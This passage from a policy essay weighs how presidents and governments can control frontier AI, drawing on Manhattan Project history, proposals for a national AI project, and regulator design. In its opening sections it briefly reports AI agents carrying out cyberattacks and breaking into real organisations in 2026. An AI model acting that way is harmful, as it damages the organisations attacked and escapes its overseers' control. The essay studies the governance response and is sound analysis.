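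The strictest measures came before the clearest evidence of danger. European legislators agreed on their rules in 2023, and Biden signed his order that year, when most of the evidence about dangerous AI was still speculative. When AI agents later carried out attacks, the United States responded with voluntary measures. This counts against the idea that elites will respond more strongly as the evidence improves, at least in the United States, where most of the leading developers are based.

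A supporter of the 2013 argument could reply that a few months is too short a test. The Force might recommend binding rules in February, and a more serious incident might persuade Congress to act. But according to Collingridge's dilemma, a technology becomes harder to control as it becomes established. By the 2026 incidents, AI companies had enough money to be among the largest single-issue spenders in an election, which they had not been in 2013.

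### Leaders, companies or incidents

The incidents cannot explain the start of the change in American policy. Trump signed the June order seven weeks before OpenAI's finding, and officials had been working on it since at least May. Models' growing ability to carry out cyberattacks is a more likely reason, since the order is mostly about cybersecurity. The incidents may have helped produce the accord and the Force, but so may the approaching election, which was 30 days away when Trump announced the Force. White House records of who proposed the Force, and when, would help distinguish these explanations.

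Companies had influence because they knew about incidents before governments did, the accord depended on their consent, and their owners and founders paid for campaigns on both sides. But they did not all want the same thing, and Public First and Leading the Future spent millions against each other. Some of the best-known technology figures could not delay the June order by more than a few days.

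Leaders seem to have affected how the government responded more than whether it did. Trump was president when the government moved from removing barriers in 2025 to testing models in 2026, so a change of president cannot explain that shift. Under both Biden and Trump, the government wanted to know what frontier models could do. Biden required companies to report this, while Trump asked them to cooperate voluntarily, although the evidence of danger was stronger by then. There are only two presidents to compare, so the difference could also come from their parties, their advisers or a more intense race with China. If it does come from the presidents, it reflects what they wanted from AI companies more than how competent they were.

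## How far the Manhattan Project carries over to AI

American officials have used the Manhattan Project as a model for AI policy. In 2024, a commission that advises Congress proposed a similar programme for AI, and in 2025 Trump compared one of his own programmes to the Manhattan Project. The history of the bomb is a guide to what a determined president could do with AI if the two cases are alike, but otherwise it may give leaders a false idea of their own power.

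### What researchers take from nuclear history

Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw on nuclear history for lessons about governing AI. She searched academic databases, a preprint archive and the web for articles and reports in English, then followed up the reference lists of those she chose. She included a work only if it was mainly about AI, engaged closely with a nuclear case or theory, and made recommendations. She sorted the works into four problem areas:

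- the early development of a transformative technology, including Leo Szilard's warnings and the failure of the Baruch Plan;
- international security, where some writers adapt Cold War ideas such as deterrence to AI;
- international institutions, where many discuss an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities;
- domestic safety rules, where the models include the regulators and liability laws of the nuclear power industry.

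Hatz's main finding is that the comparison can be useful even where the cases differ. Researchers use it to describe rivalry between states, to warn about what may fail, and to get a hearing for ambitious ideas such as international control. In the debate over an IAEA for AI, the differences themselves were informative. Inspectors can measure uranium, but software is easy to copy and hard to detect. Several writers therefore suggest monitoring advanced chips, which are physical and made by only a few companies. This also has limits, because chips give off no radiation and someone who steals a finished AI model does not need the chips that trained it.

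Hatz's selection criteria favour her finding, because they would have excluded a critic who studied the comparison, found it useless and recommended nothing. The review also covers how writers use the comparison, but not whether following their advice improved AI governance. It is good evidence that nuclear history gives researchers ideas, but they still have to test those ideas against what is known about AI.

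### Szilard's early warning

In one of the 43 works, a 2015 study of Szilard, Katja Grace examines whether a single far-sighted person reduced the danger from a new technology. According to MIRI's summary of her conclusions, *New report* (2015), Szilard correctly predicted that a nuclear chain reaction was possible and could produce a bomb thousands of times more powerful than existing ones. The historian Spencer Weart writes that for more than five years Szilard was the only person concentrating on nuclear energy and the question of secrecy.

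His actions achieved less than his foresight might suggest. In 1934 he secretly patented the chain reaction, but this neither kept the idea from others nor interested the military. He later persuaded many physicists to withhold sensitive results, until the French physicist Frédéric Joliot-Curie declined to suppress a paper on the neutrons that fission releases. Grace concludes that this paper led several powers to start nuclear programmes. The scheme needed the cooperation of everyone with an important result, so one refusal could defeat it. An AI company could undo its competitors' caution in the same way by publishing a powerful model.

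Grace thinks Szilard's efforts probably slowed the German programme, although this may not have mattered, because the programme fell far behind for other reasons. Roosevelt set up a committee after the letter from Einstein and Szilard, but she finds that it does not appear to have caused the later acceleration of American work. Szilard got Roosevelt's attention two years before anyone gave the president a convincing technical case.

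A report by Samo Burja and Zachary Lerangis argues that scientists failed to influence decisions about the bomb because they were not the ones making them. Langosco (2022), reviewing the report in *Linkpost*, accepted the weaker claim that people who want influence need to understand the institutions they are dealing with, but was not fully convinced that only decision-makers can reliably affect decisions. Frisch and Peierls held no office, and their calculation still helped change British and American policy. However, they were showing governments how to build a weapon, and scientists who asked for restraint had much less influence. The petition that Szilard organised in 1945 never reached Truman.

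### The case for a national AI project

In *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner (2024), a former OpenAI researcher, predicted that the US government would have a project to build superintelligence (AI that surpasses human intelligence) under way at some point between late 2026 and 2028. He expected frightening demonstrations to convince officials, who would then respond late and crudely but on an enormous scale, as they had to COVID-19 in March 2020. AI companies would join something like a joint venture with the government rather than be nationalised outright, and the government would deal with them much as the Pentagon deals with Boeing. A few hundred researchers would move to a secure site.

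Aschenbrenner's case depends most on the danger of theft. A trained AI model is a set of numbers, called its weights, and whoever copies them has the model without paying to develop it. He thinks a private company probably could not protect its weights from a determined Chinese effort to steal them, so any American lead could disappear very quickly. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) similarly argues that Chinese spies have almost certainly penetrated all the leading American AI companies, though outsiders cannot easily check this claim. It also concedes that a national project would be hard to set up and secure.

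Aschenbrenner also argues that private executives should not command what may become the most powerful weapon in the world, and that competition could push companies to ignore signs of danger. A government project with a clear lead could delay a training run by three months while researchers investigated a worrying result. Someone in the project would still have to judge whether the result justified the delay, and Aschenbrenner says he is not confident that the government would do this competently. He cites the slow start of the Uranium Committee as an example of how badly a government project may begin. He favors one partly because he thinks leaving superintelligence to start-ups would be worse.

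By late 2026, AI agents had broken into real organisations, and autonomous hacking was one of the demonstrations he had predicted. The government responded with a voluntary accord and a task force. His forecast runs until 2028, so it is too early to call it wrong, but the response so far is slight evidence against his view that such events make a national project inevitable.

The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission has made a more official version of the proposal to Congress. Its *Comprehensive List of the Commission's 2024 Recommendations* (2024) includes a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire artificial general intelligence, which it defines as AI that would surpass the best human minds at every task. According to the news site MeriTalk, this was the commission's top recommendation. The commission wanted Congress to fund multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and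 data centre companies. It also wanted the Pentagon to give the work a "DX rating", the highest priority for defence orders, so that suppliers would have to fill those orders before others.

Axios (2025) reported broad support in both parties for outcompeting China, at a time when neither Congress nor the Trump administration intended to regulate AI much. But the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Comprehensive List of the Commission's 2025 Recommendations* (2025) begins by recommending a single agency to deal with Chinese evasion of export controls and sanctions.

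In November 2025, Trump signed an order calling for an AI effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project" (Federal Register, *Launching the Genesis Mission*, 2025). The plan is more modest than that. Trump told the Department of Energy to combine federal scientific data, supercomputers and AI models in one platform and use it to speed up research in fields such as biotechnology and nuclear fusion. He did not tell the department to build superintelligence or take control of AI companies, so this is not the project that Aschenbrenner predicted.

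Zhang (2025), in *Likening Trump's AI mission to the Manhattan Project is sadly mistaken*, argues that the government has gone from owning its technology to renting it. During the war, the government hired the scientists and controlled the patents. Trump's order tells officials to work out who will own discoveries made with private partners and to look for computing power that companies can provide. Zhang also points out that the order uses the phrase "subject to available appropriations" six times, but this point is weak because only Congress can provide the money and presidents routinely include such wording. The government still owns the national laboratories, their supercomputers and a vast amount of scientific data. But Zhang is right about the most capable general-purpose models, which belong to private companies.

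### The case against

*Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence* (Chessen and Martell, 2025) supports a large national programme modelled on Apollo rather than the Manhattan Project. Matt Chessen co-authored several of RAND's reports on crisis exercises, and Craig Martell was formerly the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer. They argue that the Manhattan Project had one purpose, whereas AI has thousands of uses, and they expect the country that applies AI most widely to benefit most. In their view, a secret military project would slow AI's spread and make the public suspicious. They blame nuclear power's association with weapons for much of the public's distrust of it, although by their count it has caused only 11 deaths in the United States in 70 years.

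Aschenbrenner had already answered part of this by pointing out that nuclear technology also had civilian uses. The government produced the first chain reaction, and private companies later built power stations. Boeing developed bombers with the military and then used what it had learned to build the 707 airliner. He expects AI to follow the same path once the most dangerous period is over.

His examples show that a military project need not prevent civilian uses later. They are less helpful for AI, because businesses and the public already use it and a government would have to take it away from them. Chessen and Martell think knowledge of how to build AI has spread too far for that to work. A government may not need to control the whole industry. Armies depend on electricity, steel and computers, but governments usually leave most of that production to private firms and keep particular weapons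 secret. The same approach could work for AI if general-purpose models need a lot of secret adaptation before they are useful in war. Aschenbrenner's comparison with nuclear weapons is more apt if a model is dangerous as soon as its developers finish training it.

Another objection is that a declared American project could prompt a Chinese one. Chessen and Martell warn that the United States might not win the resulting race, because it would require huge amounts of electricity and construction, and China excels at providing both. They say that China adds five times as much power generation each year as America does, and that it planned 150 new reactors between 2020 and 2035. American export controls give the United States an advantage in chips, but China can partly compensate by using older chips in larger numbers.

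Supporters of a project can reply that China has been competing since at least its 2017 plan for AI, so American restraint might give away an advantage. The history of the bomb partly supports this reply. Signs of American work accelerated the German programme only slightly, while the Soviet Union greatly expanded its programme once the bomb had worked. If rivals react mainly to evidence that a technology works, an official announcement might add little, because China already has plenty of that evidence.

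Aschenbrenner also thinks that a secure American lead would give the United States time to make AI safe and the power to enforce limits on other countries. That assumes the lead would last. Hatz reports Ord's view that the key ideas would leak even under security as tight as that of Los Alamos, so rivals would stay close behind and the United States would have little time for safety work. China might also try to sabotage the project. One proposal in the review, "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", relies on the threat of sabotage to deter any country from seeking dominance through superintelligence. China could see limits enforced by a dominant United States much as the Soviet Union saw the Baruch Plan, as a way to preserve American superiority.

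Chessen and Martell's alternative does not fully avoid this problem, because Apollo was also a race against a rival. They hope that presenting the work as peaceful science would reduce the danger of conflict, but they also want it to strengthen American defence. Chinese officials would probably pay more attention to what the American military could do with the results than to the programme's name.

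### What a president can speed up

The two cases also differ in how much depends on the president.

| | Atomic bomb, 1942 | American AI, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who pays for development | The federal government | Mainly private investors and customers |
| Who chooses the managers | The government, which appointed Groves | The companies |
| What the work is for | One weapon | Many civilian and military uses |
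| Who has the best information | Officials and scientists inside the project | Competing companies |
| What inspectors could look for | Uranium and very large plants | Chips and data centres, but also software that is easy to copy |

In 1942 no company would have paid for an atomic bomb, so the United States would not have built one during the war without Roosevelt's approval. AI companies do not need a president's approval to keep working. *Silicon Sovereigns* (2026), a review essay on AI and international law, notes that by 2022 industry released all but three of the dozens of significant models that Stanford researchers were tracking, although the underlying methods had begun in publicly funded universities. If development would go ahead anyway, the leader effect on its speed is limited to the extra progress a president adds.

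That extra progress could still be substantial. In *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, Berg and Ho (2025) estimated how much computation a national project could use to train a single model. They assumed that it would spend about $244 billion a year, the same share of national income as the Apollo programme at its peak. They found that by the end of 2027 it could train a model with about 10,000 times as much computation as was used for GPT-4, roughly two years ahead of the existing trend.

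About half of this gain would come from combining resources that companies already have. Berg and Ho estimate that putting the country's AI chips under one organisation would multiply the size of the largest training run by four or five. If the largest runs would otherwise grow fourfold each year, a multiple of 4.5 is worth

log 4.5 / log 4 ≈ 1.1 years.

More money would make less difference than it might seem. Berg and Ho expected annual spending on the relevant American hardware to be about $230 billion on existing trends, even without a national project. That is nearly as much as their Apollo-sized budget. A president would contribute mainly by making competitors pool their chips and by getting them electricity quickly.

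These figures are probably closer to an upper limit than a forecast. Berg and Ho assumed ample political support and left out higher chip prices and the disruption a war over Taiwan would cause. They also acknowledge that developers need time for smaller experiments before a very large training run, and more chips cannot remove all of that delay. They made the estimate in July 2025, so a project that began in late 2026 would have only about a year to meet their date. More computation also may not make a model proportionately more capable.

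A president has some legal tools for speeding up the work. The Defense Production Act lets the government put its orders ahead of other customers', which resembles the priority Groves obtained for his materials. Forcing companies to merge their work would be much harder. When Truman seized the country's steel mills in 1952 to prevent a strike during the Korean War, the Supreme Court ruled that he needed authority from Congress. A president who wanted a Manhattan Project for AI would therefore probably need a new law or the companies' consent.

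Operation Warp Speed is a partial counterexample, because the government moved quickly without owning the vaccine companies. It did so by guaranteeing that it would buy their vaccines. Leading AI companies already have customers and investors, so a similar offer would give the government less influence over them. An able president would still matter, but more as a negotiator than as someone who could put another Groves in charge.

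The government may find it easier to slow AI development than to speed it up. It can ban chip exports or refuse permission for data centres without solving any technical problem itself. To use that power well, though, officials would need to know which developments are dangerous.

### Why control depends on information

In the 1940s, the government held most of what a president needed to know about the bomb, although secrecy kept it from many of the people who could have used it. Truman did not know until 1947 how few bombs the country had, but he could have found out by asking. A president who wants to know what an unreleased AI model can do may have to rely on the company to answer or to let officials test it. Even a president who pays close attention can do little with it unless the government has that access and people who can interpret the results.

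A calculation with invented numbers shows how much these two things can matter. Suppose officials learn of 40 per cent of serious AI incidents and correctly interpret 80 per cent of those. Even a president who acts well on every correct report can respond properly to only

0.4 × 0.8 = 32 per cent of incidents.

If officials interpreted every report correctly, this figure would rise to 40 per cent, while if every incident were reported, it would rise to 80 per cent. Hiring experts would help more than improving reporting if officials heard about almost every incident but understood few of them. Neither change would matter much if the president ignored the reports.

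Many of the works on domestic safety in Hatz's review recommend ways to get this information. Several call for a regulator with deep technical expertise to monitor AI systems during development and testing as well as after release. One proposes "affirmative safety", a principle from nuclear regulation under which developers must show that certain risks are below agreed limits. Companies would then have to produce the evidence, most of which they already hold. Others suggest that private auditors could check a company's management and security while public officials test the most dangerous capabilities. Another suggestion is that companies should decide in advance which kinds of incident they will report.

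These ideas come from industries such as nuclear power and aviation, where engineers have studied many accidents and near misses. Nobody can yet calculate with similar confidence the chance that a frontier AI model will cause a disaster, so an agreed limit would depend partly on judgement. A regulator without its own experts would have to rely on the judgement of the companies it was supposed to check.

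Experts would still need political support. *Silicon Sovereigns* discusses a book by Verity Harding, formerly global head of policy at Google DeepMind, who credits three American presidents with balancing defence and cooperation in space. In her account, this led to the Outer Space Treaty of 1967. She thinks governments now lack both the will and the capacity to do something similar for AI. Her main examples are successes, so they cannot show how often determined leaders fail. Even so, a technical agency can only report that a model is dangerous. If the company refuses to withdraw it, someone with authority has to be willing to act.

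Supporters of a national project could argue that it would solve the problem of access, since the government would run the tests and own the results. But the government would also have to judge its own work. After the war, the Atomic Energy Commission both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety. Critics said for years that these roles conflicted, and Congress separated them in 1974. Groves had a similar conflict on a smaller scale, since he ran the bomb project and controlled most of the information others needed to judge it.
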